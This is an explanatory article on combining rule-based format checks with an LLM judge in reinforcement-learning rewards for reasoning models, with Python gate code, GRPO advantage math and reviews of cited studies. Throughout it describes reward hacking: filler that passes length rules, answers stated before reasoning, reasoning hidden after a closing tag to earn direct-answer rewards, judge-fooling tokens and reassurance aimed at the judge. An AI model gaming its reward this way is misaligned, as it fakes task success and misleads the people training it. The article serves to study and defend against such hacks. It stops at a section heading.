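# Format checks and an LLM judge combined in one reward for reasoning models, and how models game them

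## Why a reward checks both form and correctness

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train many such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring procedure turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common scoring procedure, small programs check whether the attempt has the required form, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer is correct. The attempt earns its reward only if it passes both checks.

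Suppose the question is how long a pump that delivers 40 litres a minute takes to fill an empty tank of 7,200 litres. The dataset stores a correct answer, the reference answer, which here reads "3 hours". The model in training, known as the policy, writes this:

> *(opening reasoning tag)* The tank holds 7,200 litres and the pump delivers 40 litres a minute, so filling it takes 7,200 / 40 = 180 minutes. *(closing reasoning tag)*
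>
> *(opening answer tag)* The pump needs `\boxed{180 minutes}`. *(closing answer tag)*

The tags are short text markers. The box is a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result. The score of the output is

R = G1 × G2 × G3 × J

G1, G2 and G3 are structural gates, rule-based checks of form that return 1 or 0. In this example, G1 tests whether each tag occurs once and in the right place, G2 whether both sections contain text, and G3 whether the answer section holds a boxed result. J is the judge's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. R is a product reward, which multiplies the gates and J, so a single 0 makes R 0. All three gates return 1 here, and the judge, comparing "180 minutes" with "3 hours", should also return 1, so R should be 1. Without the box, G3 and therefore R would be 0, even though the arithmetic would be the same. If the box held "18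 minutes", the gates would still return 1, but J and therefore R would be 0.

### How rewards become training

A reward of 1 is informative only if other attempts at the same problem might have scored 0, so the policy has to attempt each problem several times. The usual algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an output can expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of n outputs, the reward function scores each of them, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. An output's advantage is its distance from that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

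Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of outputs with a negative one. The larger the advantage's magnitude, the stronger the effect. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the policy.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of a rewarded output in a group of eight, when rewards are either 0 or 1, as √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the share of the group that earned the reward. If one output succeeds, its advantage is about 2.47, and the seven failures get −0.35 each. If six succeed, each success gets 0.54 and the two failures get −1.62 each. A rare success therefore pushes the policy several times as hard as a common one. If all eight outputs score the same, whether 1 or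 0, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

Whether rare successes should count for so much is debatable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the outputs hardly differ in correctness. It adds that omitting the division gives less weight to questions that the policy only occasionally gets right, which may be the valuable ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, while another, DAPO, discards groups with uniform rewards. But plain GRPO is still in use. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek used it to train the domain experts behind its V4 models, released in April 2026.

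When the reward arrives only at the end of an output, as in the product reward, GRPO gives every token of that output the same advantage. In the pump example, the tags, the division and the boxed result all receive equal credit. If the reasoning had contained two errors that cancelled out, they would have received the same credit. GRPO also has no information about correctness beyond the reward. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers accepted by mistake.

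### From rules to judges

The practice of rewarding form alongside correctness spread with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. A related experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its reward as the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward came from a rule-based verifier, a program that compares the answer with a reference answer by string or symbolic matching, without a language model. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases replaced this verifier. The format reward went to outputs that put their reasoning between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share of correct attempts on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

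This design gave a format bonus, a separate reward for correct form whether or not the answer was right. If the format and correctness rewards each range from 0 to 1 and are added together, a correctly formatted wrong answer still gets half the maximum. Other developers have since made correct form a precondition for any reward. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a format check multiplies the rest of the score, so an output gets zero unless it starts with a non-empty reasoning block and contains no other. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) justifies this strictness on the grounds that a correct number without the required think-and-answer structure is suspect and should earn nothing.

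DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural reward models, which are networks trained to score outputs, for reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the researchers did use neural reward models on general requests, where no rule could score helpfulness. They limited that signal to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning because longer training on it might lead to hacking.

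This policy works only when a program can check the answers, and often it can't. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. Across a wide range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. Rules can fail on short answers too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, and also mentions differences of unit, like the pump's 180 minutes and the reference answer's 3 hours. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based verifiers for mathematics hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but they reject on average 7 to 14% of the right ones, and 42 to 65% on general science questions, so these correct outputs get the same reward as failures.

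So developers brought a language model back into the reward, but gave it a narrower task. The judge in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns YES if the two answers are essentially equivalent and NO otherwise. This is much easier than scoring an output without a reference answer. Su and colleagues found that quite different language models mostly agree on such verdicts when an expert has written the reference answer.

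Many developers now combine rule-based checks with a model judge. The search agent in *SearchArt* (2026) learns from a reward that applies rules first and uses the judge only when the rules are inconclusive, for instance because of a paraphrase or an alternative name. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. In a comparison over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers outperformed a standard rule-based mathematics checker by a modest 2.0% on average. DeepSeek's original worry remains, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) still calls learned rewards fragile and notes that single tokens can fool a judge.

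### What each check is for

Form checks help the reward program parse the output and help people interpret it. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives both reasons for its tags.

The first reason to check form is that a grader has to find the answer before it can compare it with anything. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches the output for the last boxed expression, falls back on phrases such as "final answer:", and gives no credit for correctness if it finds neither. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses the same convention in its mathematics evaluations, where the prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

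The format check also separates the reasoning from the answer, which helps human readers and protects the judge. A policy can praise its own answer in its reasoning, and a judge that reads the praise may be influenced by it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which uses a language model to score predictions, strictly extracts the tagged part and passes only that to the judge, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot affect the score.

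A policy may not need a format reward to learn the format. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, cites a project in which policies picked up the format quickly from a well-designed prompt and an accuracy reward alone. The survey adds that format rewards may lead to reward hacking of their own. The case for a bonus that teaches the format therefore looks weak. The case for a format gate is better, because grading still depends on identifying which part of the output to read.

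The judge checks whether the answer is correct, however the policy words it, and does not grade the reasoning. Su and colleagues give their judge only the last line of the output, along with the question and the reference answer.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. The textbook code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, adds 0.2 to the reward if the output contains the word "Step" or "Therefore", and 0.3 if the program can find any final answer. A policy could write "Therefore, `\boxed{0}`" in reply to every problem and collect 0.5 each time, plus another full point whenever the correct answer was 0. Under the product reward, the same trick earns nothing unless the judge makes a mistake.

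In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A policy can't learn anything from a constant reward, so no useful imperfect reward is unhackable in this sense. The practical question is which hacks a given policy will find.

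Detecting hacking requires tracking both the share of outputs that the checker accepts and the share that are correct, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does. Acceptance rising while correctness falls indicates hacking. The correctness measurement has to come from an independent check that does not feed into the reward, because the reward alone cannot distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones that the checker accepts.

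By contrast, if the policy divides wrongly, boxes "18 minutes" and gets a 0, the reward has worked as intended.

Random errors by the judge are a harder case because they reward some wrong answers. Suppose a judge randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0.1 and right answers 0.8. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning, but right answers still receive more reward and no trick of wording increases it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. This tolerance is limited and varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions.

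Systematic errors make hacking possible. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish them from random errors, which are independent of the question and the output once we know whether the answer is correct. A systematic error still depends on the question and the output, for instance on whether the output contains a certain word, so the policy can learn to trigger it. Lyu and colleagues describe judges that accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. One such acceptance is an accident. It becomes reward hacking when training makes the pattern more frequent because the judge keeps accepting it, whether or not the policy intends this.

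In the pump example, if the box contains "Thought process:" instead of "180 minutes", all three gates still return 1, and only the judge can prevent a full reward. If the box is unchanged but the reasoning is replaced with "7,200 looks like a multiple of 180, so 180 it is", every gate returns 1, the judge rightly returns 1, and the response earns the same reward as the sound calculation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines correct reasoning and a correct answer as separate quantities, and only the answer enters the reward. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) adds a separate reward for reasoning because a format reward and an answer reward together do not ensure that the logic is sound. Anyone who trains a model on R = G1 × G2 × G3 × J therefore needs to know which failures can pass every check.

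## Tag counts, tag order and non-empty sections

Gate G1 checks the tags, and gate G2 checks that the sections are not empty. They need only a few lines of Python. In the version below, `R_OPEN` and `R_CLOSE` are the tags around the reasoning, and `A_OPEN` and `A_CLOSE` are the tags around the answer.

```python
TAGS = [R_OPEN, R_CLOSE, A_OPEN, A_CLOSE]

def tag_score(text):              # graded: 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25
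    return sum(0.25 for t in TAGS if text.count(t) == 1)

def tag_gate(text):               # strict: 1 or 0
    return 1 if tag_score(text) == 1 else 0

PATTERN = R_OPEN + r".*?" + R_CLOSE + r"\s?" + A_OPEN + r".*?" + A_CLOSE

def span_score(text):             # share of the text that fits the pattern
    m = re.search(PATTERN, text, re.DOTALL)
    return len(m.group()) / len(text) if m else 0

def length_gate(reasoning, k):    # k = minimum number of characters
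    return 1 if len(reasoning) >= k else 0
```

The functions `tag_score` and `span_score` condense code from the reward that *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used to train a model on logic puzzles. *SATQuest* adapted the code from Open-R1, a public library run by the company Hugging Face.

### Counting the tags

`tag_score` checks the whole output and adds 0.25 for each tag that occurs exactly once, so a missing or repeated tag adds nothing. An output that hits the length limit mid-reasoning contains only the opening reasoning tag and scores 0.25. A second answer section lowers the score by 0.5 because both answer tags then occur twice. Without this penalty, a policy could give two different answers and earn the reward whenever the grader happened to read the right one.

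`tag_gate` is the all-or-nothing version, which returns 1 only if all four tags occur exactly once. The choice between them matters most early in training. If every output in a group lacks at least one tag, `tag_gate` gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The graded score still gives an output with three correct tags more than an output with one, so the update favours the former.

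The drawback of grading is that an output can earn credit for form alone. Zhao and colleagues keep that credit small by giving each of the two format scores a weight of 0.05, against 1.0 for a correct answer. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels much of the effect of the small weights on hard questions. With their 16 outputs per prompt, if every answer is wrong and exactly one output has a broken tag, that output's advantage is about −3.75 whatever the weight, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap in reward.

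Counting also ignores position. Four tags in reverse order still score 1.

### Order and boundaries

`span_score` uses a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that matches an opening reasoning tag, any text, a closing reasoning tag, at most one whitespace character, an opening answer tag, any text, and a closing answer tag. The function returns the length of the first match as a fraction of the output's total length. If the answer section comes before the reasoning section, nothing matches and the score is 0. If a 500-character introduction precedes a 500-character match, the score is 0.5. A strict version would return 1 if the entire output matched and 0 otherwise.

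A blank line between the two sections drops the score to 0, even though the content is the same, because the pattern permits only one newline character there and a blank line takes two. Because the score is a share, a policy can also reduce the effect of stray text by writing more inside the tags. The same 500-character introduction lowers the score by only a tenth if 4,500 characters follow in the right place.

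The pattern also wrongly accepts a reasoning section nested inside another, because "any text" includes tags. `tag_score` catches this case because the opening and closing reasoning tags each occur twice, so both functions are needed.

Some developers write separate rules for particular kinds of stray text. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, subtract 0.75 if the output contains an invented user turn. They train base models, which have only learned to continue text and may go on to write the user's next turn after answering.

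### Minimum content

Both tag functions give full marks to an output that contains only the four tags in the right order, because "any text" can be no text at all. Under the weights in *SATQuest*, this output earns 0.1. G2 is meant to close this gap.

Kazakov and Javat reward and penalize format by graded amounts. An output gains 0.375 for a closing reasoning tag and another 0.375 if text follows the reasoning section. It loses 0.6 if the reasoning section is empty, 0.5 if lines repeat too much, and 0.3 if tags are missing or unclosed. The format bonus can't exceed 0.75, which keeps it below the 1.0 for a correct answer. An output with intact tags, an answer and an empty reasoning section therefore scores 0.15 for format, and adding one word of reasoning raises that to 0.75.

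Other papers set a minimum length. *TwiSTAR* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason about a shopper's past purchases before it recommends the next product. The model gets +1 if its output has a reasoning section of at least 20 characters, and −1 otherwise. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 100 characters, explicitly to stop the policy from writing a minimal text and going straight to the answer. Twenty characters is about four English words, and 100 is a sentence or two. In Chinese and Japanese, which are among the ten languages Wu and colleagues train on, 100 characters hold much more.

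### Five outputs for the pump question

All five outputs below give the answer "180 minutes", so a competent judge would return 1 for each. ‹R› and ‹/R› stand for the reasoning tags, and ‹A› and ‹/A› for the answer tags. The examples omit the box, which G3 covers. The span scores assume the tags are as long as those in the *SATQuest* code.

| Output | Tag score | Span score | At least 20 characters | At least 100 characters |
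|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‹R›The pump moves 40 litres a minute, so 7,200 / 40 = 180 minutes.‹/R›‹A›180 minutes‹/A› | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| ‹R›7,200 / 40 = 180 minutes. I will put this after ‹A›.‹/R›‹A›180 minutes‹/A› | 0.75 | 1 | yes | no |
| ‹A›180 minutes‹/A›‹R›7,200 / 40 = 180 minutes.‹/R› | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 7,200 / 40 = 180 minutes. ‹R›See above.‹/R›‹A›180 minutes‹/A› | 1 | 0.67 | no | no |
| ‹R›This problem needs careful thought. I will go through it step by step and check my work before answering.‹/R›‹A›180 minutes‹/A› | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

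With strict gates and a 20-character minimum, only the plain solution and the filler pass. If the minimum is 100 characters, only the filler passes.

The solution that quotes a tag is as good as the plain one, but it fails because the program counts strings and can't distinguish a tag that opens a section from one that the policy only mentions. A policy that restates its instructions before starting can lose its reward this way. This error does limited damage, since training will gradually teach the policy not to quote tags. The filler is a worse problem because it earns the full reward, so training makes it more frequent. Raising the length threshold doesn't help, because that rejects concise solutions while filler can be as long as required.

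### Training without the checks

The most direct evidence on whether format checks are worth having, given that filler can pass them, comes from a model that is itself a judge. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Their "branch-and-rethink" model works in two turns. In the first, it chooses one to three criteria, such as logical reasoning or safety, and notes the problems in each response. In the second, it rereads both responses with those notes in view and puts its choice, 1 or 2, in a box. The reward is 0 for the right choice and −10 for the wrong one, but any malformed output gets −100 regardless of the choice.

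When Jiao and colleagues removed the format checks, the model skipped the analysis and wrote little more than the final choice. They add that without the checks, a messy output and a wrong choice receive the same penalty, so the policy gets no signal about which to correct and learns more slowly.

Removing the format checks had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 8B model fell from 82.6 to 82.1 and the 14B model from 84.2 to 83.3. A version that merged both turns into one scored 81.6 and 83.3. Differences of under a point may partly reflect chance, and the skipped reasoning is described only qualitatively, without a rate. The checks did much more to preserve the written analysis than to improve the choices, and the models seem to have been able to choose nearly as well while writing little of that analysis. A developer who wants to read the reasoning therefore needs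 the checks, but dropping them loses little if only the verdict matters.

Wu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained without their format reward. Their policy skipped steps, added irrelevant text or repeated itself, especially in languages with little training data, such as Thai and Swahili, and when the model was small (1.5 billion parameters). This suggests that form checks matter most while the policy is still weak. But they removed the whole format reward at once, so we can't tell how much the 100-character rule contributes.

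### Penalising answers in the reasoning section

A length rule also doesn't check whether the text in the reasoning section is reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) gives an example from medical exam questions. A man has had itchy, watery eyes for a week, and the question offers four treatments. The entire reasoning section reads "The most appropriate treatment for the patient's symptoms is Ketotifen eye drops," and the answer section gives the letter B. The reasoning sentence has 81 characters, so it would pass the 20-character rule and fail the 100-character one. In the paper's other example, the model reasons step by step, but before the opening reasoning tag.

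They designed a penalty for each behaviour:

R = 1.0 × B − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structure

B is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. To compute P_answer, a small language model converts the reasoning section into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then compares this vector with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. P_structure is a fixed penalty for too many words before the opening reasoning tag. The tests used limits between 5 and 50 words.

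This design has two weaknesses. The published formula for B doesn't cover a correct answer in the wrong format, which is what a policy produces when it gets the answer right and games the form. The list of stock phrases also includes "We can conclude the answer is", although honest reasoning tends to end that way too. One such sentence should have little influence on the vector of a long section, so the penalty presumably falls mainly on short sections, and padding should probably reduce it.

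Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from a medical exam, then tested them on 200 other questions from the same exam and 200 health questions from another benchmark. The table shows the share of outputs that broke the rules, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
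| Llama 3.2, same exam | 3% (41%) | 11% (41%) | 6% (42%) |
| Llama 3.2, other questions | 30% (18%) | 32% (20%) | 36% (15%) |
| Qwen2.5, same exam | 60% (10%) | 23% (34%) | 5% (40%) |
| Qwen2.5, other questions | 57% (12%) | 45% (19%) | 20% (19%) |

For Qwen, the penalties worked well on both tests. For Llama, they roughly halved the violations on the familiar exam, but on the other questions the model trained with penalties had the highest violation rate and the lowest accuracy. Bin Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the broader knowledge those questions require. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it's less clear why a lack of medical knowledge would make a model misplace its reasoning.

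The larger problem is that the violation rate is based on the same rules as the penalties. A lower rate shows that the policy has learned to satisfy the rules, which the reward encouraged, but the rate could fall just as far if the policy had learned to evade them. In a further comparison in the paper, overall violations were 13% without the penalties and 2% with them. The detector for leaked answers fired on at most 1% of outputs even without the penalties, so nearly all of the improvement came from shorter introductions.

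The study also had fifteen people compare outputs from the trained Llama model with outputs from the untuned one. They preferred the trained model more than five times as often, but because the untuned model had no fine-tuning at all, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalties. Two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma, also rated the outputs, but their scores for format adherence had a correlation of only 0.02, so these scores add little evidence.

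### Padding and answers that come first

A policy can pass these checks without adding useful content in several ways. The simplest is padding, where the policy reaches any minimum length with general remarks about the need to think carefully, as in the pump example. Kazakov and Javat's deduction for repeated lines catches the crudest padding, in which the policy copies a sentence until the section is long enough, but it misses filler that varies its wording.

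A policy can also state the answer first and explain it afterwards. Language models write from left to right, so text that follows an answer can't have helped to produce it, although it may lead the model to revise the answer. For example, a reasoning section might begin with "180 minutes" and then explain that this follows from the tank's capacity and the pump's rate. The output would still have the right tags in the right order and plenty of characters. The regular expression rejects an answer that comes first only when the whole answer section precedes the reasoning section, as in the third output in the pump table.

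A program could reject any output whose final answer appears near the start of the reasoning. But this would also reject outputs in which the model guesses an answer and then tests it properly, which is a good way to solve many problems.

### Reasoning that moves outside its section

Besides padding the reasoning section with other text, policies sometimes reason outside it. The best-documented cases involve hybrid models, which either think at length or answer directly, depending on the question. To save computation on easy questions, developers reward a correct direct answer more than a correct answer after thinking. In AutoThink, one such training method, a direct answer earns 2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, while an answer after thinking earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

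The reward program classifies each answer by its format. The prompt already contains the opening reasoning tag, so an output that begins with the closing tag has an empty reasoning section, and the program classifies it as a direct answer. A policy can therefore close the reasoning section immediately, reason at length after it, and still receive the higher reward for direct answers.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way reasoned in their supposedly direct answers. In one example, an AutoThink model works on a competition problem about a walk with a stop at a coffee shop. Its output starts with the closing tag, continues with phrases like "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes the closing tag a second time and arrives at the correct answer, 204. After the model's first stage of training, its supposedly direct answers to the 2024 AIME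 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, and its answers after thinking averaged 11,976. The "direct" answers were only about 9% shorter, so the intended saving had almost disappeared.

The tag count would have rejected the coffee-shop output because the closing tag occurs twice, but it would accept the same reasoning after a single closing tag. A minimum length for the reasoning section would block this trick, but it would also reject every legitimate direct answer, because a hybrid model is supposed to leave that section empty when it doesn't need to reason.

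The remaining option is to limit the length of what comes after the reasoning section. An earlier method, AdaptThink, sets one maximum length for all direct answers, which skip the reasoning section. Gan and colleagues object that a long thought about an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one, so no single limit suits both. Their method sets a separate limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the text after the closing tag in that question's outputs that used the reasoning section. If no output used the reasoning section, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A direct answer over the limit gets −2, even if correct.

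Suppose three outputs for a question use the reasoning section and follow it with solutions of 300, 400 and 500 tokens. The average is 400 and the limit is 800. A correct direct answer of 790 tokens earns 2, and one of 810 tokens earns −2.

With this rule, fewer than 10% of the outputs classified as direct answers contained hidden reasoning on each of the study's five mathematics benchmarks. Token use fell by about half compared with the original models, and accuracy rose. The limit depends on the assumption that the solutions after a proper reasoning section contain no further reasoning. If they did, the average would rise, and so would the limit for direct answers.

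## The boxed final answer and what the judge is shown

Tag counts and length rules don't identify which characters in the output are the answer, so gate G3 looks for a LaTeX box in the answer section. The program must then select how much of the output to show the judge.

### Finding the box

```python
BOX = r"\boxed{"

def find_boxes(text):             # contents of every closed box, in order
    found, i = [], text.find(BOX)
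    while i != -1:
        start = j = i + len(BOX)
        depth = 1
        while j < len(text) and depth > 0:
            if text[j] == "{": depth += 1
            if text[j] == "}": depth -= 1
            j += 1
        if depth == 0:
            found.append(text[start:j - 1].strip())
        i = text.find(BOX, j)
    return found

def box_gate(answer_section):     # strict: 1 or 0
    boxes = find_boxes(answer_section)
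    return 1 if boxes and boxes[-1] else 0
```

`find_boxes` searches for the characters that open a box, then adds 1 to a counter at every opening brace and subtracts 1 at every closing brace. The box ends when the counter reaches 0. The counter is necessary because LaTeX answers often contain braces. For example, one half is written `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, and a program that stopped at the first closing brace would extract `\frac{1`, which matches nothing. If the output hits its length limit inside the box, the counter never reaches 0 and the box doesn't count.

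Kazakov and Javat strip the tags, take the last box, and compare its contents with the reference answer using Math-Verify, an open-source rule-based verifier. Stripping the tags removes the boundary between the reasoning and the answer, so a box in the reasoning can count as the final answer if no other box follows it. `box_gate` avoids this by searching only the answer section.

Grading the last box rather than the first lets a policy correct a wrong answer it has already boxed by boxing a new one.

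The reward also needs a rule for empty boxes. `box_gate` returns 0 if the last box is empty, even if an earlier one holds the answer. Lyu and colleagues use the last non-empty box instead, so an output that ends by repeating the instruction to use `\boxed{}` can still get credit for its answer. Either way, the program should never send an empty string to the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

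### What a required box prevents

Without a marker, a program has to guess which number is the final answer. In the pump example, the first number in the reasoning is 7,200, the tank's capacity. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers to simple arithmetic tasks and measured how often checkers accepted them. A checker that took the first number as the answer accepted about 100 of 120 wrong completions. Requiring a box or the words "Final answer:" cut this to 28, and stricter number parsing removed the rest.

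Ray also tested Math-Verify on 100 completions. It accepted all ten in which the correct value appeared in the prose without a final-answer marker. Ray counts these as errors, though a more lenient developer might not. A stricter checker that required the marker rejected all ten. Ray describes this as a trade-off because the stricter checker could parse only 76 completions, while Math-Verify could parse 90. But both accepted all 40 correct completions, so being stricter had no downside on this small artificial set.

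A real policy leaves some correct answers unboxed, and a checker that reads only boxes rejects them. Lyu and colleagues compared a checker that read only the last box with a blind hand audit of 200 responses. The two disagreed on five, all correct but unboxed. Weighted to reflect the full set of responses, that is about 0.3%. Their policy was an instruction-tuned model that already boxed most of its answers, so a base model would probably have more correct answers rejected at first. Training tends to fix this, and Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a box because Math-Verify would otherwise reject their answers.

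The choice of extraction rule can also distort comparisons between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, it can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. They recommend that every study report its extraction settings.

### Three inputs for the judge

Suppose the policy gets the division wrong and adds some reassurance. The judge could receive any of three versions of its output:

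| Input | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| The box alone | 18 |
| The text after the reasoning section | As any engineer would confirm, the pump needs 18 minutes. |
| The whole output | 7,200 / 40 = 18. I have checked this three times. As any engineer would confirm, the pump needs 18 minutes. |

Showing the judge only the contents of the box hides the reassurance, but it also hides a unit written outside the box. If the policy had correctly written "`\boxed{180}` minutes", the judge would have to compare "180" with "3 hours" without knowing whether 180 meant minutes or hours. Leaving out the question makes this worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* left the question out for judges without special training, to keep them from overthinking, and included it for the trained ones.

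If the judge sees the text after the reasoning section, it also sees any unit or condition that the boxed answer leaves out. But the policy can use that text to address the judge. Without a length limit, the policy can include a whole argument, as the hybrid models did when they moved their reasoning there.

The case for showing the judge the full output comes mainly from work on evaluating finished models. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *xVerify* that pattern matching often fails on long reasoning because the output contains intermediate results, contradictions and answers that the model later withdraws. They trained judges on outputs from many models, with more than 1,000 ways of stating a final answer. Each judge reads the full output, finds the candidate answers, picks the one that best fits the question and compares it with the reference answer. Every judge was more than 95%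 accurate on the researchers' own test sets.

During training, however, the policy can adapt all of that text to the judge. The selection step looks particularly risky. In Chen and colleagues' formal definition, the choice among candidates depends only on the question and the output, and the reference answer is used only afterwards. In practice, one language model receives the question, the output and the reference answer together, so it could pick the candidate that matches the reference. Chen and colleagues did not observe this failure, which is an inference from their design.

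Showing the judge only the boxed answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Showing it the whole output doesn't solve this by itself, because a judge instructed to compare final answers may be given a bad derivation and still correctly return 1.

### Boxed answers and complete responses in VerifyBench

In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judging the box alone with judging the complete response. They collected 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them. Human annotators marked 45% of the responses as correct. Each judge received the question, the reference answer, and either the contents of the last box or the complete response, which averaged 4,553 tokens. The judge could write either 8 tokens, enough for only a verdict, or about 4,000, which let it reason first.

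The table gives results for two specialized judges, the 9-billion-parameter xVerify and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge trained in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Recall is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts.

| Judge and measure | Box alone | Complete response |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify, accuracy overall (8 tokens) | 89.07% | 90.96% |
| xVerify, accuracy in chemistry (8 tokens) | 96.48% | 96.28% |
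| xVerify, accuracy in biology (8 tokens) | 89.16% | 89.96% |
| xVerify, accuracy in physics (8 tokens) | 91.78% | 93.78% |
| 1.5B judge, recall overall (4,000 tokens) | 93.98% | 86.36% |

Showing xVerify full responses helped slightly overall and made almost no difference in chemistry. The smaller judge accepted fewer correct responses when shown the full text. Recall doesn't measure whether it also became better at rejecting wrong ones. General-purpose models improved substantially with more context and a higher output limit, but the higher limit may explain much of the gain, because several of them reason before they answer and produced no valid verdict within 8 tokens.

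Li and colleagues conclude that judges should ideally work without extraction, because it takes engineering effort and introduces its own errors. That is reasonable for evaluating models but less convincing for training, for two reasons. First, the annotators read each answer in the context of the complete response, so the study scored box-only judges against labels based on information those judges never received. Second, QwQ-32B had not trained against any of these judges, so its responses contained no text optimized to fool them. For a training reward, a gain of 1.9 percentage points seems a small benefit for letting the policy write thousands of tokens that the judge will read. Li and colleagues didn't test the middle option of showing the judge only the text after the reasoning section.

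### Several boxes

Suppose the reference answer is 180 minutes. If the answer section contains `\boxed{18 minutes}` followed by `\boxed{180 minutes}`, the last-box rule sends the second to the judge and the policy earns its reward. In the reverse order, it earns nothing. Listing both gives the policy no advantage because it has no access to the reference answer.

Two other designs give the policy an advantage for boxing several answers. If a checker accepts an output when any box matches the reference, the policy is rewarded for listing guesses. If a judge reads the whole output, it has to choose which box to grade, and might choose the one that matches the reference.

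Ray's test set includes completions with contradictory final answers. A separate check for contradictions removed no false acceptances that the marker requirement hadn't already removed. In another experiment, a simple search method learned which ready-made completions scored highest under the first-number checker. It reached an average reward of 0.97, although a strict checker accepted only 15% of the completions it chose. This shows that exploiting loose extraction can yield high reward, but the experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show whether a policy would invent contradictory boxes by itself.

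Allowing only one box would prevent the problem, but some questions need more than one answer. The benchmark in *CompassVerifier* (2025) includes questions with multiple sub-problems. If the pump question also asked how much water the tank holds after an hour, a policy might box "180 minutes" and "2,400 litres" separately, and the last-box rule would discard the first. The simplest solution is to tell the policy to put all parts of the answer in one box.

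### Two alternatives in one box

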